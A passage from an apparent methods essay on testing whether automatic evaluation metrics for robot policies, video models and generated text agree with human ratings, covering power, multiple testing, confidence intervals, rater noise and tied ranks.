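
### Significant but not useful

A small p-value is evidence that the true correlation isn't zero, which is an easy standard to meet. In *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment*, Graham and Baldwin (2014) make this point about machine translation, where almost any metric that scores whole documents has a correlation with human judgment significantly above zero.

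With enough runs, even a poor metric can correlate significantly with human ratings. In the study by Valle and colleagues, SpatialVLA had 191 successes on "pick up". With that many runs, a ρ of 0.15 has a p-value of about 0.04. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a metric with that ρ would order only about 55% of pairs the same way as the human ratings.

How good a metric needs to be depends on the job, so a lab has to choose a minimum correlation and can then test against that instead of zero. For example, if the lab wants a ρ above 0.5 and observes 0.6 over 30 runs, the p-value is about 0.0005 against zero, but a standard approximation gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.25 against 0.5. The lab can be confident that the metric is correlated with the ratings, but not that it meets the requirement. A confidence interval would show this more directly.

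### Testing whether one metric beats another

People who propose a metric usually want to show that it's better than an existing one. Testing each metric separately doesn't show this, even if only the new one's correlation is significant. As Graham and Baldwin explain, one correlation can differ significantly from zero while another doesn't, without the difference between them being significant. For example, if two metrics have correlations of 0.648 and 0.636 with the same ten ratings, the first is significant and the second isn't, but they differ by only 0.012, the smallest possible difference between two distinct values of ρ in an untied sample of ten.

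The test has to be about the difference. It also has to allow for the fact that people rated each run only once, so that a lucky or unlucky rating affects both correlations. Graham and Baldwin recommend the Williams test for this. Call the metrics A and B and the human ratings H. The test uses three Pearson correlations, namely $r_{AH}$, $r_{BH}$ and the correlation between the metrics themselves, $r_{AB}$:

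$$t = \frac{(r_{AH}-r_{BH})\sqrt{(n-1)(1+r_{AB})}}{\sqrt{2K\frac{n-1}{n-3}+\frac{(r_{AH}+r_{BH})^2}{4}(1-r_{AB})^3}}$$

with n − 3 degrees of freedom and

$$K = 1-r_{AB}^2-r_{AH}^2-r_{BH}^2+2\,r_{AB}\,r_{AH}\,r_{BH}.$$

The more closely the two metrics agree with each other, the smaller the difference the test can detect between their correlations with human ratings. If A and B agree about nearly every run, little of that difference can be noise.

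In *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026), an AI judge's scores for 40 dialogues had a correlation of 0.309 with one person's ratings, while BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference text, had a correlation of 0.015. The difference is not statistically significant under the Williams test (p = 0.179). If the two metrics had had a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the same difference would have given a p-value below 0.01 (recomputed).

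Graham and Baldwin applied the test to metrics from a 2012 translation competition. For Spanish-to-English, the metric with the highest correlation was not significantly better than the next four. The share of metric pairs with a significant difference ranged from 3% (Czech-to-English) to 82% (English-to-French), and no metric significantly outperformed BLEU in every language pair. They warn against ranking a metric by how many others it beats, because a metric that resembles many others can reach significance against them more easily.

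The Williams test assumes normally distributed scores, and it can easily miss real differences when the correlations are modest. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, checked this on ROUGE-1, a metric that scores a summary by the words it shares with a reference. They made a worse version of the metric by letting it use only a random portion of each summary's words, then counted how often each test detected that the original was better, which the Williams test almost never did.

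Deutsch and colleagues think the Williams test misses differences between metrics when correlations with human scores are low. When they ranked whole systems, ROUGE-1 had a correlation of about 0.6, while metrics in a 2019 German-to-English translation competition averaged 0.9. In that competition, the test found 81 significant differences among 231 pairs of metrics. When Deutsch and colleagues shifted the correlations down to an average of 0.6, it found only 3. Most of the correlations in the study by Valle and colleagues are 0.6 or lower, so the Williams test would probably miss many differences there too.

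The test that did best in the simulation was a paired permutation test. For two metrics scored on the same robot runs, it would first convert each metric's scores to ranks, so that they are on the same scale. It would then go through the runs, swapping the two metrics' ranks on each run with probability one half, and compute the difference between the two metrics' correlations with the ratings. The swaps are random because, if the metrics are equally good, it shouldn't matter which of them a rank came from. After thousands of repetitions, the p-value is the share of differences at least as large as the one in the original data.

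This test also has a minimum sample size. With five runs, there are 2⁵ = 32 patterns of swaps, and swapping every run only reverses the sign of the difference, so the two-sided p-value can't go below 2/32 = 0.063. The test needs at least six runs to reach 0.05.

An alternative, the paired bootstrap, draws runs at random with replacement, keeping each run's rating and two metric scores together, and recomputes the difference in correlation for each new sample. If nearly all the differences have the same sign, one metric is probably better. In the simulation by Deutsch and colleagues, the bootstrap found fewer real differences than the permutation test, and almost none when they ranked whole systems. Every system had summarised the same documents, so they also had to choose what to resample. Resampling only the documents supports conclusions about those particular systems. Conclusions about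 new systems require resampling the systems too. A robotics lab likewise has to choose whether to resample scenes, policies or both.

Valle and colleagues chose velocity instability but describe no test comparing it with other metrics. The closest competitor is acceleration instability, which measures changes in acceleration instead of velocity. Excluding the two combinations of task and model with fewer than ten runs, each metric has the higher correlation in five cases, and the difference is never more than 0.06 (a recount from their results). This gives no real evidence that either metric is better. They have published their results, so somebody could run the paired test.

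Even researchers who test for significance don't all use the same method. In *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers have validated metrics for generated text. They found that studies used different significance tests, datasets and correlation measures, which makes it hard to compare one metric's validation with another's.

### When a study runs 290 tests

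Each test at a threshold of 0.05 has a 5% risk of a false positive, a significant result where there is no real correlation. The chance of at least one false positive grows with the number of tests. A lab that tries 13 unrelated, worthless metrics on the same task has about a 49% chance that at least one will be significant.

Valle and colleagues started with thirteen metrics and split six of them into three versions each, using position, orientation or both. That makes 25 variants, each tested on 12 combinations of task and model. Ten of the 300 correlations couldn't be calculated or are missing, which leaves 290. If none of the variants were related to the grades, about 15 of these correlations would still be significant at 0.05. Valle and colleagues use that threshold and mention no correction for the number of tests when they describe their statistical tests.

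These false positives would probably come in clusters. The variants measure similar things, so a chance pattern in one set of grades could make several of their correlations significant at once. The average would still be about 15, but one study might have two and another fifty.

The metrics are clearly related to the grades, since chance can't explain the results as a whole. Without OpenVLA's two very small samples, 242 correlations remain, and about 185 are significant by the t formula (recomputed from the published coefficients and run counts). Chance alone would produce about 12. Only 6 of the 185 are negative, whereas chance would give roughly equal numbers of each sign. Individual weak correlations are still doubtful, especially when someone picks one from the table to justify using a particular metric on a particular task.

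The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. As Deutsch and colleagues explain, this keeps the probability of even one false positive at or below the original 5%. For 242 tests, the threshold becomes about 0.0002.

The correction produces many false negatives. By the same recomputation, only about 95 of the 185 significant correlations would remain significant. For velocity instability, five of the eight moderate or strong correlations would remain significant. One of the three that would not is the ρ of 0.500 for SpatialVLA on "put in", whose p-value of about 0.0007 would be convincing in a study with a single test.

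Correcting for multiple tests is an even bigger problem in small studies. With ten runs, one metric needs a ρ of 0.648 to be significant. If the lab tests five metrics, the Bonferroni correction lowers the p-value threshold to 0.01, which raises the required ρ to 0.794 in the York table. With seven runs and 290 tests, even perfect agreement would not be significant.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient because it controls the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The researcher sorts the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its position in the list times 0.05/m, and declares that result and every one before it significant. In the study by Valle and colleagues, about 180 of the 185 results would remain significant. Some of the remaining results may well be false positives, up to about one in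 twenty on average, and there is no way to tell which.

Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, used this method in a study small enough to check by hand. People watched 16 videos of robots in awkward situations, such as making a mistake, and rated six possible reactions, including apologising and asking for help. Five language models rated the same reactions from written descriptions of the situations. For each model and reaction, the team computed ρ across the 16 situations. Ten of the thirty correlations are undefined because the model gave every situation the same score, which leaves twenty.

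Eleven of the twenty correlations are significant after the correction. The strongest one that isn't is GPT-3.5's ρ of 0.54 for whether the robot should explain why it did something. It would have been significant as a single test, because the cutoff for 16 items is 0.503. But its p-value is about 0.031 by the t formula, and as the twelfth smallest of twenty it had to be no larger than 12 × 0.05/20 = 0.030 (recomputed from the rounded coefficients, assuming the correction covered only these twenty tests). Under Bonferroni, the threshold would have been 0.0025 and only six results would have been significant, excluding GPT-3.5's 0.69 for asking for help.

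A lab with few runs can avoid most of this loss of power by choosing one metric and one task before anyone grades the runs. It can then test that correlation at the full 0.05 significance threshold. The lab can still report its other correlations, but as hypotheses to test on new runs.

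## Why a real agreement can fail to reach significance

Even a lab that tests one metric on one task, at the full 0.05 threshold, can miss a real correlation. The power of the test is the probability that it detects a correlation of a given true size. The true correlation, ρ, is the value the lab would find if it graded a very large number of runs of the same kind. With 80% power, a common target, about one study in five would miss the correlation and report a false negative. Studies with ten or fifteen runs usually have much less power than that.

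### How power depends on the number of runs

Suppose the true ρ is 0.5 and many labs each grade nine runs. Their results scatter around 0.5, but not symmetrically, because ρ can't go above 1. Fisher's transformation removes most of the asymmetry by stretching the scale near its ends:

$$z = \operatorname{atanh}(\rho) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

A ρ of 0.5 becomes 0.549, and a ρ of 0.9 becomes 1.472. Fieller, Hartley and Pearson (1957), in *Tests for Rank Correlation Coefficients*, found that the transformed Spearman coefficient roughly follows a normal distribution with variance 1.06/(n − 3), if the underlying data are normal. Its standard error is therefore

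$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1.06}{n-3}}.$$

A result is significant at the two-sided 5% level when its transformed value is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The power is then approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{atanh}(\rho)}{\sigma} - 1.96\right),$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. With nine runs, σ is 0.420, so a true ρ of 0.5 lies only 1.31 standard errors from zero. The power is Φ(−0.65), or about 26%. With fifteen runs it is about 46%, so the lab would still miss the correlation more often than not.

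Solving the formula for n gives the number of runs needed for 80% power:

$$n \approx 3 + 1.06\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\operatorname{atanh}(\rho)}\right)^2.$$

The 0.84 appears because 80% of a standard normal distribution lies below it. Detecting a true ρ of 0.5 takes about 31 runs, and detecting a true ρ of 0.3 takes about 90.

| True ρ | Power, 9 runs | Power, 15 runs | Power, 30 runs | Power, 60 runs | Runs for 80% power |
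|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11% | 18% | 35% | 62% | 90 |
| 0.5 | 26% | 46% | 79% | 98% | 31 |
| 0.7 | 54% | 83% | 99% | over 99% | 15 |

These figures are approximate, and a little optimistic for the smallest samples. With nine runs, the formula gives a significance cutoff of ρ = 0.68, but the exact cutoff is 0.700. Using the exact cutoff lowers the power for a true ρ of 0.5 from 26% to about 22%. A Bonferroni correction for five metrics raises the number of runs needed for that ρ from 31 to about 44.

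Even a large study can lack power once its runs are divided among tasks and models. In the study by Valle and colleagues, detecting a true ρ of 0.29, the threshold for moderate agreement, with 80% power would take about 97 runs. Only three of the twelve task-model combinations have that many (a recomputation).

### What a confidence interval adds

A lab that reports only "not significant" leaves out how large the correlation could still be. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true values that are compatible with the data. Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, proposed an interval that uses the same transformation, with a standard error that grows with the observed coefficient r:

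$$\operatorname{atanh}(r) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1+r^2/2}{n-3}}.$$

The last step is to convert both ends of the interval back to the ordinary scale with the tanh function. For an observed ρ of 0.50 over fifteen runs, the transformed value is 0.549 and the standard error is 0.306. The ends are −0.051 and 1.149, which convert to −0.05 and 0.82. The result isn't significant, because 0.50 is below the cutoff of 0.521 for fifteen runs. The interval is compatible with a metric that has no relation to the ratings and also with one that follows them closely.

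Genua and colleagues' single-task correlations between low jerk and high ratings have similarly wide intervals (all recomputed, ignoring ties). For inserting a peg, ρ is −0.55 over 9 runs, with an interval from −0.90 to 0.24. For plugging in a charger, ρ is 0.84 over 8 runs, which is significant, but the interval runs from 0.20 to 0.98. For closing a drawer, ρ is 0.54 over 14 runs, and the interval, from −0.03 to 0.84, includes zero even though the correlation just passes the significance test. The two methods can disagree near the threshold because the interval's standard error is larger than the one that applies when the true ρ is zero.

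A lab can also choose its sample size to get a confidence interval of a certain width. If it expects a ρ of about 0.5 and wants an interval no wider than 0.4, it needs about 64 runs. Halving the width to 0.2 takes about 246 runs, roughly four times as many.

### Ten models and thousands of votes

The same arithmetic applies when the items are whole models, but the small sample is easier to overlook because the study may include hundreds of videos and thousands of human judgements. Deng and colleagues computed their ρ of 0.96 from ten models, and the human checks of three other recent video benchmarks used between nine and twelve.

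*AxE* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether video models still show the right events when a task changes slightly, for example when a person wraps a marker in paper instead of a towel. A program turns each video into a list of timed events and compares it with the events in a real recording to produce a Fidelity score. This score ranked nine models much as human voters did (ρ = 0.90).

*Can 4D Foundation Models Remember?* (He, Averbuch-Elor and Ma, 2026) tests whether models keep track of an object after it leaves the camera's view. Each model sees only part of a 360-degree video, and the full video shows where the hidden object really went. The paper's benchmark, PersistBench, scores whether the object still exists, moves as it should and looks the same. Across twelve methods, these three scores had correlations with human judgements of 0.944, 0.566 and 0.986, respectively.

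In *Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test*, Fan, Chi and colleagues (2026) combine 22 metrics into one score for videos of robots handling objects. Fifteen experts rated over 1,200 real and generated videos, and their ratings correlated with the combined score at ρ = 0.91. The paper's results tables list nine models.

The intervals in the next table are recomputations with the Bonett-Wright formula. They are rough, especially for the highest coefficients.

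| Check | Models | ρ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, overall score | 10 | 0.96 | 0.78 to 0.99 |
| Xu and colleagues, Fidelity | 9 | 0.90 | 0.48 to 0.98 |
| Fan and colleagues, overall score | 9 (assumed) | 0.91 | 0.52 to 0.99 |
| He and colleagues, existence | 12 | 0.944 | 0.76 to 0.99 |
| He and colleagues, motion | 12 | 0.566 | −0.06 to 0.87 |
| He and colleagues, appearance | 12 | 0.986 | 0.93 to 1.00 |

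The motion result of 0.566 is below the significance cutoff of 0.587 for twelve items, and its confidence interval includes zero. The agreement may still be moderate, as He et al. describe it.

The motion result rests on 676 comparisons between two methods, so each of the twelve methods took part in about 113. The share of comparisons that a method won has a standard error of about 5 percentage points (recomputed, treating the votes as independent). Four times as many votes would cut that to about 2.4 points and give a more accurate human ranking of the twelve methods. But the sample would still contain only twelve methods, and the extra votes would not show how well the metric would rank a thirteenth.

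This doesn't matter if the twelve methods are the only ones anyone wants to rank, because ρ then describes the whole list. But people use benchmarks to score new models. Deng and colleagues scored 25 models and compared only ten with human votes, so relying on the benchmark for the other fifteen means generalising from those ten.

Xu and colleagues give 95% intervals for their correlations, but they calculated them by resampling the human comparisons while keeping the nine models fixed. The intervals therefore show how much ρ might change with different votes on the same models, but leave out how much it might change with different models, which is usually the larger uncertainty when there are only nine.

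The missing uncertainty estimates also affect their negative results. They compared Fidelity with older measures such as motion smoothness, found that none of the older measures had a correlation above 0.44 with human preference, and concluded that these measures don't follow human preference. With nine models, a ρ of 0.44 has a confidence interval from about −0.35 to 0.86 (recomputed), so some of those measures could follow human preference fairly well across a wider set of models. A test on nine models would detect a true ρ of 0.5 only about a quarter of the time.

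Fan and colleagues draw finer distinctions from a similar number of models. They asked 13 people to tell real videos from generated ones, then correlated each model's benchmark scores with its success at fooling them. The Pearson correlation was 0.874 for video quality, 0.753 for physical realism and 0.679 for the overall score. They conclude that realistic appearance and physics convince people most. If these correlations cover the nine models in the tables, the recomputed intervals are 0.50 to 0.97, 0.18 to 0.94 and 0.03 to 0.93, so the order of the three could easily be due to chance. Three of the nine are also versions of one model, WoW, built on different base models. Related models tend to resemble each other, so these nine may provide less information than nine independent ones.

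Deng and colleagues also measured how far their benchmark's score for a single model can be from its human score. The average difference was 0.002, and the limits of agreement, which should contain about 95% of the differences, were −0.108 and 0.112. The paper describes calibrating the scores first, but the published differences match those between the uncalibrated scores. The five models that people liked best have human scores between 0.500 and 0.573. The gaps between those scores are smaller than the typical error, so the benchmark can separate good models from poor ones but can't reliably order the best five.

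### When the raters are noisy

Errors in the ratings themselves can also cause false negatives, and more votes do help with these. One rater may miss a collision, and another may be stricter in the morning. Even a perfect metric can't predict random errors, so they lower its correlation with the ratings. Statisticians call this attenuation, and Charles Spearman described it in 1904.

The size of the effect depends on reliability, the share of the variation in a set of scores that comes from real differences between the runs and not from error. If R is the reliability of each set of scores and the errors are independent, then

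$$\rho_{\text{observed}} \approx \rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{metric}}\,R_{\text{ratings}}}.$$

The formula is exact for Pearson's correlation and approximate for Spearman's. A program that computes jerk from a recorded run returns the same value every time, so its reliability for that run is 1 and only unreliability in the ratings lowers the observed correlation. A true correlation of 0.6 then shows up as about 0.46 if the ratings have a reliability of 0.58, and as about 0.58 if they have a reliability of 0.95. An AI judge that gives different scores to the same video would have a reliability below 1, which would lower the observed correlation further.

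Averaging over several raters is the usual way to raise reliability, because their independent errors partly cancel. If one rater's reliability is R, the average of k similar raters has a reliability of

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}.$$

Starting from 0.58, it takes about fourteen raters to reach 0.95. The next table combines this formula with the earlier one for power to illustrate how many runs a lab would need to detect a true correlation of 0.6 with 80% power.

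| Raters per run | Reliability of the average | Correlation the lab would see | Runs needed | Total ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 38 | 38 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 26 | 78 |
| 14 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 22 | 308 |

Whether to add runs or raters depends on which takes more time, running the robot or rating the runs. If a run takes an hour on real hardware and a rating takes a minute, using three raters instead of one saves twelve runs but requires 40 extra ratings. Going from three raters to fourteen saves only four more runs and adds 230 ratings. In a simulator, where runs are quick, the lab would do better to grade more runs with one rater each.

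Noise is hardly a problem for some rating schemes. Liu and colleagues report that the expert grades in Eval-Actions have a reliability of 0.88 for one expert and 0.99 for the average of all ten. They also compared each expert's ranking with the consensus of the other nine and found an average ρ of 0.91 (standard deviation 0.06 across experts). With a reliability of 0.88, a true correlation of 0.6 would still appear as 0.56.

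But those figures may not carry over to other studies. The experts knew whether each run had succeeded and were told to consider task completion first. Since 37.4% of the annotated runs are failures, some of the agreement comes from all the experts giving failed runs low grades. Among successful runs alone, the real differences between runs are smaller while the errors may be just as large, so the reliability is probably lower.

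A lab that knows the reliability, R, can correct for attenuation by dividing the observed correlation by √R. This estimates how well the metric correlates with the runs' underlying quality, but it adds no data. In the earlier example of ρ = 0.50 over fifteen runs, a reliability of 0.58 would give a corrected value of 0.66, with an interval from −0.07 to 1.07. The result is no closer to significance, and the upper end is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1. Averaging and correction also don't remove errors that all the raters share, such as overlooking something the camera didn't capture.

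### Significant results that are too large

Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. With nine untied runs, ρ must be at least 0.700 in either direction to be significant. If the true value is 0.5, every significant positive correlation is therefore too high by at least 0.2. Under the normal approximation, significant correlations average about 0.79 with nine runs, but would average about 0.54 with 31.

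The exaggeration gets worse as the true correlation gets weaker. If the true correlation is 0.3, significant positive correlations from samples of nine runs average about 0.78, and about one in 36 significant correlations is negative. A reader who sees only the significant correlations could not tell these metrics from ones whose true correlation with human ratings is about 0.8.

The charger result may be an example. If the true correlation were, say, 0.6, any significant result from eight runs would overestimate it, including the observed 0.84. Genua and colleagues also report the correlations for their other tasks, including the weak and negative ones, so readers can see that 0.84 was the best of several. Reporting only the charger task would have made the metric look much better.

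Exaggerated results also lead to poor planning. A second lab that trusted the 0.84 might conclude that eight or nine runs would be enough to confirm it. If the true value is 0.5, a study that small would probably not reach significance, and the lab might wrongly decide that the metric doesn't work on its robot.

### What to do after a null result

The simplest response is to draw no conclusion, as Valle and colleagues did for OpenVLA on "put in" and "put on". The interval for velocity instability runs from −0.39 to 0.85 for "put in" (9 runs) and from −0.10 to 0.99 for "put on" (6 runs), both recomputed, ignoring ties. With intervals this wide, the metric could be useless or very good on either task.

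Reporting the interval is better still, because other labs can then combine the result with their own. Some researchers calculate power after the study, treating the observed correlation as the true one. This adds no information, because for a given sample size this "observed power" depends only on the p-value. It is always about 50% for a result right at the significance threshold. Power calculations are useful when the assumed correlation comes from outside the study's own data, such as the smallest value that would make the metric worth using.

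To show that a metric does *not* agree with raters, a lab needs an equivalence test. It chooses a range of correlations too small to matter, for example −0.3 to 0.3, then tests whether the true correlation is significantly above the lower limit and significantly below the upper one, each at the one-sided 5% level. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the range.

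A test to show that the true correlation lies within ±0.3 can't succeed with fewer than 32 runs, because the 90% interval would extend beyond those limits even if the observed ρ were exactly zero. To have an 80% chance of success when the true correlation is zero, the lab would need between 90 and 100 runs. It would need fewer if it only wanted to rule out strong positive agreement. An observed ρ of zero over 12 runs is just enough to show, at the one-sided 5% level, that the true value is below 0.5.

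Some existing null results are informative by this standard. For OpenVLA on "move near", velocity instability had a correlation of 0.066 with the grades over 69 runs. The 90% interval is about −0.14 to 0.26 (recomputed, ignoring ties), which is within −0.3 to 0.3 and below the threshold for moderate agreement. This is evidence that the metric is a poor guide for that model and task, whereas the result from nine runs on "put in" is not evidence either way.

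### Planning to detect only large effects

Some researchers accept low power to detect weak correlations because they think a weakly correlated metric wouldn't be worth having. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) make this argument in detail in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, which compares seven automatic metrics of counterfactual explanations with ratings from 167 people. A counterfactual explanation tells a person what would have to be different for an AI model to reach another decision, for example which features would have to change for it to classify a mushroom as "edible" instead of "poisonous".

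The participants gave 2,004 sets of ratings, about 24 for each of 85 explanations. But the explanations came from three datasets, which the power analysis treats separately, so the sample sizes are 30, 30 and 25. Liedeker and colleagues calculate that these samples give 80% power to detect correlations of 0.5 or more. They argue that a metric that could replace human judgement would correlate with it at least that strongly, and that a metric with a correlation below 0.3 would have little practical use. The correlations were generally weak and varied between datasets, and they conclude that the metrics miss important aspects of how people judge explanations.

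The argument is sound if the question is whether a metric can replace people. A replacement would need a correlation of perhaps 0.8, which a test on even 25 items would almost certainly detect. The power figure is slightly too high, however. For a true correlation of 0.5, Fisher's formula for Pearson's correlation gives 81% power with 30 items but only 73% with 25. For the rank correlations the team used, the figures are about 79% and 71% (all recomputed).

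This reasoning is weaker for metrics with a true ρ between 0.3 and 0.5, which it leaves out. A metric with a true ρ of 0.4 could help a lab decide which items people should look at first, yet the study would fail to detect the correlation about half the time. A weak result also doesn't rule out a strong correlation. An observed ρ of 0.2 over 30 items has a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.53, so the true value could still be above the team's threshold for a large effect.

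Power was lower still for the second part of the study, which tested whether all seven metrics together could predict the ratings. By the team's figures, the samples give 80% power only if the metrics together explain at least 40% of the variation in the ratings. Detecting 30% would take about 42 explanations per dataset. Metrics that together explain 30% have a combined correlation of about 0.55 with the ratings (the square root of 0.30), which is large by the study's definition. The plan was therefore inadequate for detecting some large effects.

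Rater noise makes a real correlation even harder to detect. Liedeker and colleagues report low agreement between individual raters, and higher but still modest reliability for the averaged ratings. If that reliability were 0.6, for example, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.39, and a test on 25 items would detect it only about 46% of the time. A power analysis should use the correlation the lab expects to observe after allowing for noise in the ratings.

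### Using a weak metric alongside human ratings

A metric that is too weak to replace raters can still reduce the number of ratings a lab needs. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) describe prediction-powered evaluation, a method they developed for machine translation. People rate the outputs of two systems on a few texts, and an automatic metric scores the outputs on many more.

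The same method could compare two robot policies, A and B, that attempt the same scenes. People rate both policies' runs on a random sample of the scenes, and the metric scores the runs on all of them. For each scene, the lab takes the difference between A's score and B's. The estimate of how much better people would find A is

$$\hat{\delta} = \lambda\,\bar{F}_{\text{unrated}} + \left(\bar{Y}_{\text{rated}} - \lambda\,\bar{F}_{\text{rated}}\right),$$

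where $\bar{Y}$ is the average difference in human ratings, $\bar{F}$ is the average difference in metric scores, and λ sets how much weight the metric gets.

Suppose a lab has 1,000 simulated scenes and people rate 50 of them. On those 50, A leads by 0.6 points in the human ratings and by 1.1 on the metric, so the metric overstates A's lead by 0.5. On the other 950, A leads by 1.0 on the metric. With λ = 1, the estimate is 1.0 + (0.6 − 1.1) = 0.5. This is slightly below the raters' 0.6 because A's lead on the metric is larger in the 50 rated scenes than in the rest, which suggests that those 50 happened to suit A.

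If the rated scenes are a random sample and λ is fixed, a biased metric doesn't bias the estimate. The metric's bias is the same on average in the rated and unrated scenes, so it cancels when the formula subtracts one from the other. With λ = 0, the formula uses only the human ratings.

The method reduces random error. Gao and colleagues show that, with the best λ and many more unrated items than rated ones, the variance of the estimate falls by a share equal to the squared Pearson correlation between the human differences and the metric differences. Evaluators can cut the number of human ratings by the same share without losing precision, which is 64% for a correlation of 0.8, 25% for 0.5 and 9% for 0.3. A negative correlation also helps, because λ can be negative.

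The proposed Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio ranks metrics by this saving, averaged over all pairs of systems. It uses the differences between systems on individual texts, whereas Spearman's ρ over whole systems uses only one average per system. In a study with ten systems and 500 rated texts, the ratio would use 45 correlations, each calculated from 500 points, instead of a single correlation calculated from ten. In tests on six translation datasets, it separated metrics better and ranked them more consistently than the existing system-level measures did.

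When samples are very small, chance alone makes a useless metric look slightly helpful, because squared correlations are never negative. With 15 rated scenes, such a metric would appear to save about 7% of the ratings on average. The lab also has to estimate λ from the same few ratings, and the usual confidence interval relies on a normal approximation that may fail. Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test that avoids the approximation, but it assumes that the human and metric differences are jointly symmetric around their averages.

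A translation system or a robot policy in a simulator can produce thousands of extra outputs for very little money. On real hardware, someone has to set up and supervise every unrated run, and a lab that has done that work may find it cheaper just to rate the run.

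## What tied ratings do to the coefficient and the test

The formulas for power and confidence intervals assume that no two runs share a value, but human ratings are often tied. The engineers who graded runs for Valle and colleagues could only choose high, medium or low, so any four runs must include a tie. SpatialVLA succeeded at "pick up" in 191 runs, and 132 of those got a high grade. About 52% of the pairs among these 191 runs are tied (recomputed from the published counts). Even if the engineers had used the three grades equally often, about a third of the pairs would have been tied.

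Ties matter less in system-level checks, because two averages over many runs are seldom exactly equal. In run-level checks, ties limit how high ρ can go and make the usual p-value less reliable.

### Midranks and the highest possible ρ

Suppose people grade two of six runs high, two medium and two low. The high runs share ranks 1 and 2, so each gets the average of the two, a midrank of 1.5. The medium runs each get 3.5 and the low runs 5.5. The ranks still average 3.5, as they would without ties, but they are less spread out.

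Suppose a metric gives the six runs six different scores and puts both high runs first, both medium runs next and both low runs last. No metric without ties could agree better with these grades. But its ranks run from 1 to 6, and each is half a place away from the run's midrank, so ρ is 0.956 instead of 1.

The same limit can be derived for any set of grades. The squared distances of the ranks 1 to n from their average add up to (n³ − n)/12. Replacing the ranks of t tied runs with their midrank removes the spread within that group, which is (t³ − t)/12. The ratings are left with a spread of

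$$S = \frac{(n^3-n)-\sum(t^3-t)}{12},$$

where the sum covers every tied group. If the metric's order is perfect, its ranks within each tied group average exactly to the group's midrank, and the numerator of Pearson's formula is then also S. The denominator is the square root of S times (n³ − n)/12. Dividing gives the ceiling:

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{1-\frac{\sum(t^3-t)}{n^3-n}}.$$

For the six runs, each of the three tied pairs contributes 2³ − 2 = 6, so ρ can be at most √(1 − 18/210) = 0.956. The same formula applies when the metric has ties and the ratings have none. If both tie exactly the same runs, ρ can reach 1.

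With many runs spread evenly over k grades, the ceiling is close to √(1 − 1/k²), which is 0.87 for two grades, 0.94 for three and 0.98 for five. A three-level scale therefore lowers the ceiling only slightly if raters use all three grades evenly. The ceiling falls when most runs get the same grade. In the study by Valle and colleagues, it ranges from 0.94 for π0 on "put in" to 0.81 for SpatialVLA on "pick up" (recomputed, leaving out the two combinations of task and model with fewer than ten runs).

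Differing ceilings can distort comparisons between models. On "pick up", velocity instability has a ρ of 0.699 for π0 and 0.561 for SpatialVLA, but the ceilings are 0.91 and 0.81. Dividing each ρ by its ceiling gives 0.77 and 0.69, which shrinks the gap from 0.14 to 0.08. These shares estimate the ρ that a finer ranking would have given only if the three grades are a coarse version of some underlying order and the metric's ranks rise roughly linearly with that order.

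Some ratings barely vary. *Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues, 2025) describes POLLUX, a benchmark of Russian texts written by language models, for which experts scored most aspects of each text as 0, 1 or 2. The average score for avoiding excessive repetition was 1.99. If one text in a hundred had scored 1 and the rest 2, a metric without ties would have had a ρ of only 0.17 even if it ranked every repetitive text below all the others. We can therefore learn very little about a metric from a low ρ on such a criterion.

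### Six runs and ninety arrangements

OpenVLA's successes on "put on" are an example of the six-run case, with two runs in each grade. The sample is small enough to count every possibility by hand.

Six untied runs have 720 possible orders. Swapping two runs with the same grade changes nothing, so with three tied pairs, only 720/(2 × 2 × 2) = 90 arrangements of the grades are distinct. If the metric has no relation to the grades, all 90 are equally likely. The possible values of ρ are about 0.12 apart, which is why the 24 metric variants with a result for these runs have only five different values.

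The p-values in the table are recomputations, as are the counts of arrangements.

| ρ | Arrangements with exactly this ρ | Exact two-sided p-value | p-value by the t formula | Metric variants with this ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.956 | 1 | 2/90 = 0.022 | 0.003 | 3 |
| 0.837 | 2 | 6/90 = 0.067 | 0.038 | 9 |
| 0.717 | 5 | 16/90 = 0.178 | 0.109 | 9 |
| 0.598 | 4 | 24/90 = 0.267 | 0.210 | 2 |
| −0.478 | 6 | 36/90 = 0.400 | 0.338 | 1 |

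Three variants reach 0.956, the highest ρ possible with these tied ratings, so they put the six runs in perfect order. A reader unaware of this limit might look for a mistake that kept them from reaching 1. A ρ of 0.837 means one pair of neighbouring runs with different grades is in the wrong order.

Whether a ρ of 0.837 is significant at the 0.05 level depends on the test. The t formula gives a p-value of 0.038, and the exact test gives 0.067. Nine of the 24 variants, including velocity instability, have this ρ, so 12 variants are significant under the t formula but only 3 under the exact test.

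Even the three perfect orders are weaker evidence than they look. They come from the position-only versions of three metrics that measure how abruptly the same model commands change, so they amount to little more than one result. A metric unrelated to the ratings also has a 1 in 90 chance of producing a perfect order in the right direction, and Valle and colleagues tried 24 variants on these runs, which raises the odds of at least one perfect order by chance.

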